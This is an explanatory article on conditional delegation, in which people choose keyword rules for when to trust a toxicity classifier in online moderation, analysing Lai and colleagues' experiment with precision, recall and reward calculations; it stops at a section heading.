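# Conditional delegation between people and AI classifiers

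## What is conditional delegation?

In conditional delegation, people decide in advance on which kinds of cases they will use an AI system's decisions, and they leave all other cases to human review, another method or no action. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) named the approach in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. They call the cases that people pick out for the model a trustworthy region, meaning inputs on which its decisions are reliable enough to use. They tested the approach with 240 people on content moderation, which is finding and removing abusive or rule-breaking comments in online communities, using a classifier based on BERT, a language model that predates today's chatbots.

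Conditional delegation was developed for tasks with too many cases for people to review individually, such as moderating a busy forum. Much earlier research on collaboration between people and AI concerned high-stakes decisions, such as a judge's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, where a person can review every case alongside the model's prediction. Each moderation decision matters far less, but handing the whole job to a model is still risky because models make mistakes, and they make more on unfamiliar material.

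### What a classifier puts out, and how to score it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A toxicity classifier takes the text of a comment and returns a number between 0 and 1, which its developers usually treat as the probability that the comment is toxic, meaning insulting, hateful or threatening. Comments that score above a chosen threshold, often 0.5, are labeled "toxic". The score also indicates the model's confidence, which is high at 0.98 or 0.02 and low at 0.55. Developers train the classifier on comments that people have labeled, which fits it to whatever patterns separate the toxic ones from the rest, instead of writing the criteria by hand.

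To define the usual measures, suppose that a forum receives 100 comments, of which 20 are toxic and 20 contain the word "idiot".

| Contains "idiot"? | Classifier's verdict | Really toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Toxic | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Yes | Not toxic | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| No | Toxic | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No | Not toxic | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| All comments | | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of toxic comments in a set before anyone applies a model. Here it is 20% for the whole forum and 60% (12 of 20) among the comments with "idiot". *Precision* is the share of reported comments that really are toxic. If the forum reports everything the classifier labels toxic, it reports 20 comments, 15 of them correctly, so precision is 75%. *Recall* is the share of all toxic comments that the forum reports, which is also 75% here (15 of 20). Raising the threshold for reporting a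 comment tends to increase precision but reduce recall. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which people use the model's decision. It is 100% if moderators use the classifier's decision on every comment and 20% if they use it only on comments containing "idiot". Lai and colleagues use "coverage" more loosely, for the number of comments that a rule applies to.

These figures hold only for the comments they were measured on. Data that resemble the training data are *in-distribution*, and data that differ from them are *out-of-distribution*. The difference is called *distribution shift*, and it often lowers a model's performance. Moderators can expect distribution shift because, as Lai and colleagues point out, a moderation team would probably apply a model trained on an existing dataset to its own platform. A classifier trained on arguments between Wikipedia editors may do badly on a gaming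 forum where friends routinely call each other idiots. The forum's moderators often have no labeled comments of their own, so they cannot simply calculate how badly the classifier does there.

### Three ways to share the decisions

In the most common arrangement, the model gives advice and a person decides every case. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the example of a radiologist who consults a computer vision program while reading a medical image. The person makes each decision after seeing both the case and the model's output, so every case gets human judgment and requires human work. The same is true of what Nalisnick and colleagues call combination, in which a formula merges a person's answer with the model's. For example, one project identified supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications of images with those of a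 neural network, which still required someone to look at each image.

A second arrangement saves labor by letting the model decide most cases and pass the rest to a person. In the simplest version, the model decides when it is confident, meaning its score is close to 0 or 1, and a moderator decides the rest. More elaborate systems train a separate component, the "rejector", to estimate whether the person or the model is more likely to be right about each case. In both versions, the system chooses who decides each case, and it does so after deployment. Nalisnick and colleagues describe this arrangement as common in online moderation, where a model usually detects the obviously prohibited content and people use their knowledge of cultural context to settle ambiguous cases.

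In conditional delegation, people decide before deployment which cases to hand to the model. They base the conditions on properties of the input that anyone can check without running the model, such as whether a comment contains a certain word. Lai and colleagues describe this as "proactive" human agency, in contrast to reacting to a model's outputs one at a time.

The condition can concern either the input or the model's confidence. A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the model's *calibration*, the degree to which its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and a model can be confidently wrong on data unlike its training data. A condition on the input, such as "the comment contains 'idiot'", doesn't depend on the model's confidence and is easy to read, discuss and withdraw. But it is coarse, because the same word can appear in friendly teasing and real abuse, and somebody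 first has to find out which words mark comments that the model classifies well. A rule also doesn't adjust when the forum's slang changes, whereas a rejector at least evaluates each new case.

Researchers use "defer" and "delegate" inconsistently. In work on "learning to defer", researchers train a model to hand cases over to a person. In discussions of automated advice, "deferring" often means that the person gives way to the model. Nalisnick and colleagues use "delegation" for routing a case to either party, while Lai and colleagues use it for people entrusting cases to a model. From here on, a person *delegates* cases to a model, and a model *hands* cases *over* to a person. "Defer" appears only in the names of methods.

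### Delegation rules in content moderation

In the system that Lai and colleagues built, each delegation rule uses a keyword. If a comment contains the keyword and the classifier labels the comment toxic, the system reports it. Moderators find suitable keywords by searching a collection of comments. A search for "idiot", for example, lists the comments that contain the word, along with the classifier's label for each. Moderators who can't think of a keyword can load random comments instead.

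The moderator then reads the comments and judges whether the classifier's labels are right. A filter narrows the list to the comments labeled toxic, which deserve the most attention because only they will lead to action. In the invented forum, the classifier labels ten comments containing "idiot" as toxic, and nine of those labels are correct. The moderator does not have the "really toxic" column and has to rely on reading and judgment instead. If the labels look right and the word is common enough to be useful, the moderator adds it to the list of rules and searches for the next one.

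After deployment, the system reports each new comment that contains any of the chosen words and that the classifier labels toxic. It then hides the comment or sends it to a person for review, depending on the community's policy. The system takes no action on comments that contain none of the chosen words, even if the classifier labels them toxic.

Moderators on Reddit already did something similar without a model. Reddit consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, run by volunteers, many of whom rely on a program called AutoModerator. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), the Reddit user Chad Birch wrote it to help moderate a gaming community, and the company adopted it across the site in 2015. Moderators give it words or patterns, and it flags or removes whatever matches. A keyword rule that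 reports every comment containing a given word, without using a model, is called a *report-all rule*.

Report-all rules and delegation rules look almost alike, but they require different judgments. Someone writing a report-all rule has to judge whether comments containing a certain word are toxic, while someone writing a delegation rule has to judge whether the classifier is right when it labels comments containing that word toxic. A word as ordinary as "you" would be useless in a report-all rule, but it could work in a delegation rule if the classifier is good at distinguishing attacks from plain forms of address.

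On the 100 invented comments, a report-all rule for "idiot" reports all 20 comments containing the word, 12 of which are toxic, so its precision is 60%. Its recall is also 60%. The classifier alone reaches 75% on both measures. A delegation rule for "idiot" reports only ten comments, nine of which are toxic, so precision rises to 90% but recall falls to 45%. A delegation rule can never catch more toxic comments than the report-all rule for the same keyword or the classifier alone, because it reports only comments that both the keyword and the classifier pick out. The gain in precision isn't guaranteed, since it depends on the word and the model, and other numbers in the table could have produced a different ranking.

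Real moderation logs contain many mistakes that a second check might have prevented. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of logs from 24 subreddits, about 4.3 million entries. In one case, AutoModerator removed a comment about people who were "too entrenched in education" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Another filter removed a remark that began "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot". Under a delegation rule for "idiot", that remark would have stayed up if the classifier had recognized it as harmless.

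Reddit is now moving away from keywords. In August 2026 it widened access to Rules Hub, a tool that uses a large language model to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), moderators write the rules, can test them on older posts, and choose whether a suspected violation goes to a review queue or is removed automatically. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) adds that Rules Hub and two other tools will eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions, but that Reddit will leave existing workflows alone until it has proven the replacements with moderators. As in conditional delegation, people decide beforehand what the model may do. However, whether a comment falls under a rule such as "be civil" depends on the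 model's interpretation, whereas anyone can check whether it contains the word "idiot".

### Why precision matters to volunteers

A wrong report takes up a moderator's time, and Reddit moderators are unpaid. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 of them about the queue where reported and filtered items wait for review. Fifty-seven spent more than five hours a week on moderation, and 14 of those spent more than twenty. Several emphasized that filtered content appears only in the queue, so a harmless comment stays hidden until a moderator finds it there and releases it. One respondent usually had fewer than 150 items waiting and cleared them in under ten minutes, so a false report took only seconds to handle. Review takes longer when a moderator has to leave the queue to read the surrounding conversation or check a user's history, as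 most respondents regularly did.

Automation can therefore create work as well as save it. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others for *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*. They found that AutoModerator made moderation more efficient but could also add unnecessary tasks. Open-source software projects have a similar problem. In *Nip it in the Bud*, Hsieh (2023) reports that oversensitive moderation bots add false alarms to the workload of already overburdened maintainers.

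The logs that Alipour and colleagues examined show roughly how often moderators correct bots. About one in seven moderation actions belonged to a case on which moderators disagreed, and almost half of these disputed actions were in cases that involved a bot. When a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, 93% of the sequences were a bot removal followed directly by a human approval. These figures do not measure AutoModerator's precision, because most of the subreddits were political or controversial, and some reversals simply restored whole threads that moderators had taken down temporarily. The figures also omit some errors, because moderators in the political communities rarely reversed removals for words like "idiot", even when the comment was harmless.

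A classifier can frustrate moderators just as quickly. Lai and colleagues ran a version of their model on a subreddit, where it reported every comment it labeled toxic, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because too many of the reports were false. The paper presents this as an anecdote and gives no figures, so we can't tell how inaccurate the model was, but even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false reports when toxic comments are rare. The classifier in the table wrongly flags only 5 of 80 harmless comments, about 6%. On a calmer forum, with 20 toxic comments in every 1,000, the same error rates would produce 15 correct reports and about 61 false ones. Precision would drop from 75% to about 20%, and four out of five reports would waste a volunteer's time. On the real subreddit, distribution shift may also have increased the model's error rates.

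For these reasons, Lai and colleagues prioritize precision and coverage over recall. Volunteers cannot act on every toxic comment anyway, and AutoModerator already skips comments that don't match its rules. This choice is reasonable for everyday rudeness, but the paper acknowledges that missed cases could matter more in other workflows. On a forum where people post about suicide, one missed comment may be worse than fifty false reports. Moderators there would need another way, such as user reports, to find the comments their delegation rules leave out.

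## When does a rule make a classifier more precise?

A delegation rule raises precision when the classifier's "toxic" verdicts are right more often on comments that contain the keyword than on comments that don't. The classifier's overall precision is the average of its precision on these two groups of comments, weighted by the number of "toxic" verdicts in each. On the invented forum, the classifier's precision is 90% on comments containing "idiot" and 60% on the others. With ten "toxic" verdicts in each group, its overall precision is 75%.

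The same average limits what a rule can gain. If a share w of the "toxic" verdicts falls on comments with the word, the gain is (1 − w) times the difference in precision between the two groups. For "idiot", that is half of 30 points, or 15. A word that appears in nearly every comment the classifier flags can't change much, because the rule then reports almost everything the classifier would have reported. A rule also can't add much to a classifier that is already precise. Lai and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 89% on Wikipedia comments, so no rule could add more than 11 points there. On Reddit comments its precision was 54%, so a rule could add up to 46.

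Moderators normally use a list of words, and the same reasoning applies if the first group is all comments containing any word on the list. But a comment containing two of the words counts only once, so the list's precision can differ from the average of the words' precisions. Suppose two words each produce ten reports, nine of them correct. The correct reports are for the same nine comments, but the two mistakes are for different ones. Each word has a precision of 90%, but together they produce eleven reports, nine of them correct, for a precision of 82%.

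### When delegation is more precise than report-all

Moderators could also use the word without any model, so a delegation rule has to be worth more than the report-all rule for the same word. Three numbers decide this:

- b is the base rate among comments containing the word. For "idiot" it is 12 out of 20, or 0.6.
- h is the share of those toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 9 out of 12, or 0.75.
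- f is the share of the harmless comments with the word that it flags by mistake, here 1 out of 8, or 0.125.

Of all comments containing the word, a share bh is toxic and flagged, and a share (1 − b)f is harmless and flagged. The delegation rule reports both, so its precision is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

For "idiot" this gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The report-all rule has precision b. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the formula by h gives b / (b + (1 − b)f/h). The denominator is smaller than 1 exactly when f is smaller than h, so delegation is more precise than report-all exactly when the classifier flags a larger share of the toxic comments containing the word than of the harmless ones.

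Doctors use a similar approach when they give a second test only to patients who tested positive on the first. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) give the example of latent tuberculosis, where one strategy is to start with a skin test and run a laboratory test only if the skin test is positive. They report that requiring both results to be positive usually raises precision, but may not when the two tests are highly correlated.

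A keyword and a classifier are highly correlated if the classifier reacts to the keyword itself. If it flags every comment containing a certain slur, h and f both equal 1, and the delegation rule reports the same comments as the report-all rule. One of the mistakes that Lai and colleagues print looks like an example. A Pakistani gamer complained on Reddit about being banned for typing a slur against Pakistanis, and the classifier labeled the complaint toxic. Delegation can even lower precision if the classifier flags friendly jokes full of swearing and misses calmly worded abuse. With b at 0.6, h at 0.5 and f at 0.7, precision would fall from 60% to 52%.

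At a fixed base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of h to f. Pollanen (2026) makes this point in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, which derives the same formula for tools that predict which defendants will be arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. Multiplying the odds that a comment is toxic by this ratio gives the odds that a report is correct. Among comments containing "idiot", toxic ones outnumber the rest by 12 to 8, or 1.5 to 1. The classifier's ratio is 6, so it makes 1.5 × 6 = 9 correct reports for every false one. If toxic comments are rare, the ratio has to be much higher to reach the same precision. By Pollanen's figures, for half of a tool's positive predictions to be correct, it needs a ratio of 9 at a base rate of 10% and a ratio of 99 at a base rate of 1%.

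### What precision leaves out

A rule can have high precision and still be a bad choice, because precision does not count the toxic comments that the classifier misses. Lai and colleagues therefore also measured what they call *reward*, the number of toxic comments reported minus the number of harmless ones reported. Participants in their experiment earned ten cents for every 100 toxic comments that their rules reported and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless ones, with a maximum bonus of two dollars.

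If n comments contain the word, the report-all rule earns n times b − (1 − b), and the delegation rule earns n times bh − (1 − b)f. Subtracting one from the other shows that delegation earns more only when

(1 − b)(1 − f) > b(1 − h).

The left side is the share of comments that are harmless and that the classifier clears. These are the false alarms that delegation removes. The right side is the share that are toxic and that the classifier clears, which delegation loses. For "idiot", delegation removes seven false alarms and loses three toxic comments, so the reward rises from 4 to 8.

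Two invented examples, each a word that appears in 1,000 comments on an imaginary forum, show how precision and reward can conflict. For "clown", b is 0.6, h is 0.8 and f is 0.2. For a slur that people there almost always use as an insult, b is 0.95, h is 0.7 and f is 0.5.

| Rule (invented figures) | Toxic comments reported | Harmless comments reported | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
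| "Clown", report-all | 600 | 400 | 60% | 200 |
| "Clown", delegation | 480 | 80 | 86% | 400 |
| Slur, report-all | 950 | 50 | 95% | 900 |
| Slur, delegation | 665 | 25 | 96% | 640 |

With "clown", the classifier removes 320 false alarms but lets 120 toxic comments through. With the slur, there are only 50 false alarms to remove. The classifier removes half of them but lets 285 toxic comments through, so precision rises by one point while the reward falls by 260.

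This kind of conflict arises only for words that are toxic more than half the time. If b is at most 0.5 and h exceeds f, the left side of the condition is larger than the right, and delegation does better on both measures. Moderators can check the condition without knowing b, h or f by reading comments containing the word that the classifier labeled "not toxic". If most of them are harmless, delegation earns more than report-all. Reading only the comments labeled toxic shows how precise the delegation rule is, but not whether the classifier is discarding correct reports.

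Using reward instead of precision also changes how the rule compares with the classifier alone. On the invented forum, the classifier by itself reports 15 toxic and 5 harmless comments, for a reward of 10. Restricting it to comments with "idiot" raises precision but lowers the reward to 8, because the ten reports this excludes were mostly right. A restriction increases the reward only if most of the reports it excludes are wrong.

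### When false reports cost more

In the reward, one false report cancels one correct report. Lai and colleagues say they simplified it this way so that participants could follow the calculation. Medical researchers use a more flexible version called *net benefit*. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* defines it as the number of patients whom doctors rightly treat, minus a weight times the number they treat unnecessarily, all divided by the total number of patients. Researchers compare this with the net benefit of treating everyone, which corresponds to a report-all rule, and of treating no one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 performance measures, recommends always reporting a measure of this kind.

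The weight expresses how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer would do four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. Doctors should then do the procedure whenever the risk exceeds 20%, and each unnecessary procedure counts a quarter as much as a correct one. The reward in the moderation experiment corresponds to a weight of 1, or a threshold of 50%.

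For the invented slur, delegation removes 25 false alarms but loses 285 toxic comments, so it is better only if the harm of one false report is more than 11.4 times the benefit of one correct report. For "clown", the break-even ratio is 0.375. A forum that only sends reports to a review queue, where a moderator can dismiss most of them in seconds, would have little reason to delegate the slur. A forum that automatically hides reported comments might have reason to, especially if some members use the word about themselves.

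### Which real words work

To find out whether suitable words exist, Lai and colleagues calculated the precision of individual words on two sets of labeled comments. The Wikipedia set comes from *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), for which at least ten crowd workers judged whether each comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack. The majority found an attack in 11.7% of the comments. Lai and colleagues trained their classifier on about 70,000 of these comments and kept 23,000 others for testing. The Reddit set comes from *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (Qian, Bethke and colleagues, 2019) and contains 22,324 comments from ten subreddits with a reputation for toxicity. Crowd workers labeled 5,257 of them, or 24%, as hate speech.

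These base rates and the classifier's precision and recall let us estimate how well it separated toxic from harmless comments. On Wikipedia, it caught 71% of the toxic comments and flagged an estimated 1% of the harmless ones, a ratio of roughly 60. On Reddit, it caught 78% of the toxic comments and flagged an estimated 20% of the harmless ones, a ratio of roughly 4. Toxic comments were twice as common on Reddit, but the classifier's precision was lower there because it flagged a much larger share of the harmless comments.

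A stricter threshold helped little, as precision rose to just 58% when Lai and colleagues counted only scores above 0.93 on Reddit. Recalibrating the scores to better match how often the model is right would not have solved the problem either. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that preserves the order of cases leaves the ratio of h to f unchanged at the corresponding threshold. To do better, moderators would have to find words that identify comments on which the classifier performs differently.

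Lai and colleagues considered every word that appeared in at least 100 comments and picked the ten that were most precise as delegation rules. On both sites, all ten rules were more precise than the classifier alone. They were also generally more precise than report-all rules for the same words, but this gain was much smaller on Reddit. Four of the ten Reddit words were slurs, and reporting every comment that contained them was already very precise.

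The top ten words are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lai and colleagues selected them and measured their precision on the same labeled comments. The Wikipedia list consists of words such as "college", "July", "quality" and "username", which have no obvious connection with abuse. If a word appeared in 100 Wikipedia comments, the classifier, at its average rates, would label only about nine of them toxic, and the chance that all nine labels are right is about one in three even if the word makes no difference. With many such words to choose from, some were bound to reach the top by luck. Moderators couldn't have found these words without labels, and Lai and colleagues warn that discovering good words in practice could be very challenging.

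A better test is to choose words for a reason other than their precision, such as how often the classifier relies on them. One part of the classifier picks out a few words from each comment, and another part classifies the comment using only those words. Lai and colleagues listed the 15 words that the first part picked out most often on each site. On Wikipedia, most of the 15 made the classifier more precise when used as delegation rules. On Reddit, only six did: "she", "her" and four slurs and insults. The other nine included "stupid", "hate", "you" and the running example, "idiot". When the classifier flagged a Reddit comment containing one of those nine words, it was wrong at least 46% of the time. So the words a classifier relies on most are a poor guide to where it is reliable, at least on data unlike its training data.

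The rewards on Reddit follow the same pattern as the invented slur. Two real slurs dominated them, earning 1,305 and 1,182 as delegation rules, but reporting every comment that contained either word was at least as good. Based on the published figures, the classifier alone would have earned only about 600 on the whole Reddit set, so a moderator could have beaten it without a model by reporting every comment that contained one of these words. Qian and colleagues' method of collecting comments probably contributed to this. They chose hostile subreddits, where people are likely to mean a slur as an attack, and then searched for conversations containing hate keywords, which made such words unusually common.

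### Why "you" can be a good delegation rule

On Wikipedia, "you" had the highest reward of any delegation rule that participants wrote, at 1,272. Seven of the ten words with the highest rewards were equally ordinary, including "I", "your" and "my". "Fuck" had a reward of 665, about half that of "you".

Suppose 10,000 comments contain "you" and 15% of them are attacks. A report-all rule would produce 1,500 correct reports and 8,500 false ones, for a precision of 15% and a reward of −7,000. If the classifier performs on these comments as it did on the whole Wikipedia set, the delegation rule would report about 1,065 attacks and 100 harmless comments, for a precision of 91% and a reward of about 960. The word has a low b but a high ratio of h to f. This fits Lai and colleagues' explanation that the word succeeds because the classifier is good at telling attacks from comments that simply address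 someone.

A rule for "you" leaves the classifier with a large part of its usual work, and the keyword adds little to the reward, most of which comes from the classifier. Without any rules, the classifier would have earned roughly 1,700 on the same comments, according to an estimate from its precision and recall. The rule is valuable to moderators who want to delegate many cases with a single rule, but those who mainly want to improve a classifier's precision need words that exclude more of its mistakes. On Reddit, where the classifier was much worse at separating attacks from ordinary remarks, the rule for "you" was less precise than the classifier alone.

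Its success on Wikipedia also depends on how common attacks are. Wulczyn and colleagues drew about two-thirds of their comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, because only 0.9% of comments in a random sample were attacks, too few for training a classifier. At that base rate and with the same error rates, the classifier's precision would fall from 89% to about 36%. A delegation rule for "you" would then do more harm than good unless at least about 1.6% of the comments containing the word were attacks. The real figures may be somewhat better, since harmless comments by people in the middle of a dispute are probably harder to classify than random ones. But moderators who test a word on a collection with an unusually high share of attacks will overestimate the rule's precision in ordinary use.

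## What happened when 240 people wrote delegation rules?

Researchers with labeled comments can calculate which words make good delegation rules, but moderators usually have to judge for themselves. Lai and colleagues tested whether people without special training could choose good rules by asking 240 crowdworkers to search through comments and pick keywords. Half worked with the Wikipedia test comments and half with the Reddit comments. Their rules made the classifier more precise on both sites. On Wikipedia, delegation was also more precise than report-all rules, but on Reddit it had no advantage over them.

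### The classifier and its explanations

Lai and colleagues trained five versions of their classifier. The versions differed in how much weight they gave to recall compared with precision, and the experiment used one that leaned towards precision. To summarize its performance, the paper uses the *F1 score*, which combines precision P and recall R in a single number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. It was 0.79 on Wikipedia and 0.64 on Reddit. The whole drop came from precision, since recall was slightly higher on Reddit. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, fell from 95% to 78%. A program that never reported anything would have done almost as well on Reddit, because 76% of the comments there were not hate speech.

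Participants saw none of these figures, since the experiment was meant to imitate moderators who adopt a model someone else developed. Some saw explanations of the classifier's behavior. On average, the classifier bases its prediction on 15% of the words in comments it labels toxic and on 2% of the words in the rest. Highlighting those words gives a *local explanation*, which covers a single prediction. If the classifier labels a friendly remark toxic and the only highlighted word is a swearword, a reader can see that the swearword caused the error.

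A *global explanation* describes a model's behavior as a whole. In this study, it was a list of the 15 words the classifier relied on most often on each site. On Reddit, nine of the 15 made poor delegation rules.

### What the participants did

For each site, Lai and colleagues recruited four groups of 30 people, who saw different information:

- The *labels group* saw the classifier's verdict next to each comment.
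- The *highlights group* saw the verdicts and, in comments labeled toxic, the highlighted words.
- The *word-list group* saw the verdicts, the highlights and the list of 15 words, each of which was a button that started a search.
- The *manual group* saw only the comments and wrote report-all rules.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. All lived in the United States and had a long record of approved work. About three-quarters said they knew little or nothing about AI, and almost two-thirds said the same about content moderation. They first judged four practice comments, including "I just made a fucking great steak!", which contains a swearword but attacks nobody. Lai and colleagues excluded six people who got at least half of these wrong, which left 234.

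Each participant had to submit at least ten rules and could stop any time after that. Their bonus depended on the reward. The instructions advised them to look for words that were common, that marked comments on which the classifier was accurate, and that covered different kinds of toxicity. The screen showed how many comments their rules matched and how many of those the classifier labeled toxic, so they could track coverage but had to estimate precision by reading.

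### Two ways to score a list of rules

A participant's list can be scored rule by rule or as a whole. For each rule r, let N(r) be the number of comments that contain the rule's word and that the classifier labels toxic, and let T(r) be the number of those that really are toxic. *Mean rule precision* is the average of T(r)/N(r) over all the rules on the list, so a rare word counts as much as a common one.

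*Union precision* treats the list as one large rule. It is the share of comments that really are toxic among those that contain at least one of the words and that the classifier labels toxic. Common words influence it more because they produce more reports. For the manual group, which has no classifier, both measures count every comment that contains a listed word.

Mean rule precision and union precision can differ widely. Suppose nine rare words each produce ten reports, nine of them correct, while one common word produces 1,000 reports, half of them correct, and no comment contains two of the words. Mean rule precision is 86%, but union precision is 53%. Mean rule precision is a fairer measure of how well someone chooses individual words, but moderators would notice union precision because it determines what share of the reports in their queue are wrong.

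### The results on the two sites

The table gives the average for each group. The two rewards for the classifier alone are estimates.

| Measure | Labels | Highlights | Word list | Manual | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, mean rule precision | 94.0% | 93.2% | 94.8% | 78.8% | 89% |
| Wikipedia, union precision | 94.2% | 94.6% | 94.3% | 78.7% | 89% |
| Wikipedia, reward | 860 | 846 | 941 | 488 | about 1,700 |
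| Reddit, mean rule precision | 62.6% | 60.9% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54% |
| Reddit, union precision | 67.6% | 64.2% | 59.4% | 69.4% | 54% |
| Reddit, reward | 1,514 | 1,188 | 984 | 1,722 | about 600 |

Delegation was more precise than the classifier alone on both sites and by both measures of precision. Lai and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for these differences. If the rules had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Other crowdworkers would therefore probably get similar results with the same classifier and comments. The experiment had only one classifier and two sets of comments, so we can't infer from the p-values whether the same would happen with another classifier or on another site.

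On Wikipedia, the three delegation groups also did better than the manual group on both measures of precision and on reward. About 6 in 100 reports were wrong with delegation, compared with 11 for the classifier alone and 21 for the report-all rules. Lai and colleagues call this complementary performance, meaning that people and the model do better together than either does alone.

On Reddit, mean rule precision was almost the same in all four groups (p = 0.864). Union precision and reward differed only because the word-list group scored lower. Its union precision was lower than that of the manual group (p = 0.004) and the labels group (p = 0.028), and its reward was lower than the manual group's (p = 0.018). The labels and highlights groups did not differ significantly from the manual group on any of these measures.

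On Reddit, then, delegation had no advantage over keyword rules without a model, but it was more precise than the classifier alone. This was true even for the word-list group, although its union precision of 59.4% was barely above the 58% that the classifier reached with no human effort at a strict confidence threshold of 0.93. The labels group did clearly better than the threshold, but about a third of its reports were still wrong.

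The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that delegation and report-all rules are equally good on Reddit. Lai and colleagues sized their groups to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points in precision. The labels and manual groups differed by less than two points in union precision, which is far too small a gap for the experiment to show whether one group really did better.

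### Which words people chose

The comparison with the manual group mixes two effects, because the delegation groups had a classifier to filter out harmless comments and also chose different words. On Wikipedia, between 61% and 70% of people in the delegation groups chose "fuck", compared with 37% in the manual group. This difference was sensible because many Wikipedia editors swear without attacking anyone. A rule that reports every comment containing the word would include many harmless ones, but the classifier was good at telling harmless swearing from attacks.

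On Reddit, 55% to 59% of people in the delegation groups chose "fuck", which was not among the manual group's ten most popular words. The classifier was much worse at recognizing harmless swearing there, so the rule was imprecise. The manual group relied more on ethnic slurs, which were often precise enough without a model. Lai and colleagues conclude that seeing the classifier's verdicts helps people find good rules when the model performs well but may mislead them when it performs badly.

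Researchers could separate the two effects by scoring every list with and without the classifier. The experiment's data would allow this, but the paper does not report it. For the most precise words on Reddit, adding the classifier generally increased precision a little. The manual group's words might therefore have done even better as delegation rules, which would mean that the choice of words, as well as the classifier, contributed to the trouble on Reddit.

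Participants also seem to have thought about delegation rules much as they would about report-all rules. The ten most popular words in every group were swearwords, slurs or insults. "You", the most rewarding delegation rule on Wikipedia, was in no group's top ten, even though it was the word the classifier used most and the word-list group had a button for it. A short tutorial apparently didn't teach most people to choose words based on how well the classifier handles them.

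It is also unclear how much participants gained from inspecting the classifier, because the experiment had no group that applied a ready-made list of swearwords to the classifier's verdicts. Most words on the classifier's own list improved its precision on Wikipedia, so an unchecked list might have produced much of the gain there.

### What the extra precision cost

The rules increased precision on Wikipedia by discarding most of the classifier's reports, including correct ones. Lai and colleagues do not report recall for the participants' rules, but we can estimate it from the rewards. With a union precision of about 94%, a reward between 846 and 941 corresponds to roughly 900 to 1,000 correct reports and about 60 false ones. The test set contained about 2,700 personal attacks, so the average list of rules caught about a third of them, compared with 71% for the classifier alone.

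This is why the delegation groups earned only about half the reward that the classifier would have earned alone. The claim of complementary performance on Wikipedia holds for precision but not for reward, which determined participants' pay. On Reddit, by contrast, all three delegation groups earned more than the classifier would have alone, because most of the predictions their rules excluded were wrong.

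Participants submitted an average of 10.6 to 12.3 rules, depending on the group, and most apparently stopped soon after reaching the required ten. A team of moderators could build a longer list over several months and cover many more comments, although the words they added later might be less precise than the obvious first choices. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of rules limits their results.

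A more serious problem is that there was an easier way to make the classifier more precise on Wikipedia. The most cautious of the five versions that Lai and colleagues trained had 95% precision and 55% recall. Without any rules, it was about as precise as the chosen version combined with the participants' lists, and it caught roughly 1,500 attacks instead of 900 to 1,000. Developers could have picked it using the labeled Wikipedia comments they already had. Raising the chosen version's confidence threshold might have had a similar effect, but Lai and colleagues examine thresholds only on Reddit and never compare them with rules at equal coverage.

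On Reddit, the most cautious version of the classifier had a precision of only 58%, the same as the chosen version at the 0.93 threshold, while the labels group reached 67.6%. But delegation did not beat every simpler method available to moderators or developers on either dataset. On the unfamiliar Reddit data, the rules did better than a stricter classifier but had no advantage over report-all rules. On the familiar data, they beat report-all rules but not a stricter classifier.

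### Explanations made people faster but not more precise

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved precision or reward on either site. The main benefit was speed. The labels group wrote 1.2 rules per minute, the highlights group 1.4, and the word-list group 1.5. Only the difference between the labels group and the word-list group was significant (p = 0.031). The manual group also wrote 1.5 rules per minute, so the word list only made up for the time people spent checking the classifier's verdicts.

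The word list saved time because people copied from it. In the word-list group, 35% of the rules were words from the classifier's list, compared with 24% in the manual group, which never saw the list. Lai and colleagues describe this as priming, in which participants adopted the suggested words without carefully checking how the classifier performed on them.

The damage was larger than the difference in precision suggests. Two slurs dominated the rewards on Reddit. Based on how many people in the word-list group chose each one, these two words alone should have earned the group an average of about 1,550. Its actual average was 984, so its members' other rules lost them more than 500 each on average. The same calculation gives a loss of about 140 for the labels group and 200 for the highlights group. These figures are rough because some comments contain more than one of the words, but they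 support the explanation that the list led people to add common words that produced many false reports.

A better list could prime people usefully. Lai and colleagues suggest ranking words by a proxy for precision, such as the classifier's confidence, or reminding people to look for wrong verdicts. They did not test either idea. The highlights seem to have primed people less, perhaps because they were scattered across many comments.

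The delegation groups also searched, filtered and browsed more than the manual group, between 45 and 55 times on average compared with 38. Lai and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, though some of the difference may reflect the interface, since the manual group had no verdicts to filter by. Extra activity is also not obviously good for volunteers who are short of time. The labels group spent an average of 12.7 minutes on the task and the manual group 9.7, though the differences between the groups were not quite significant (p = 0.074).

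### Did people notice that the classifier was worse on Reddit?

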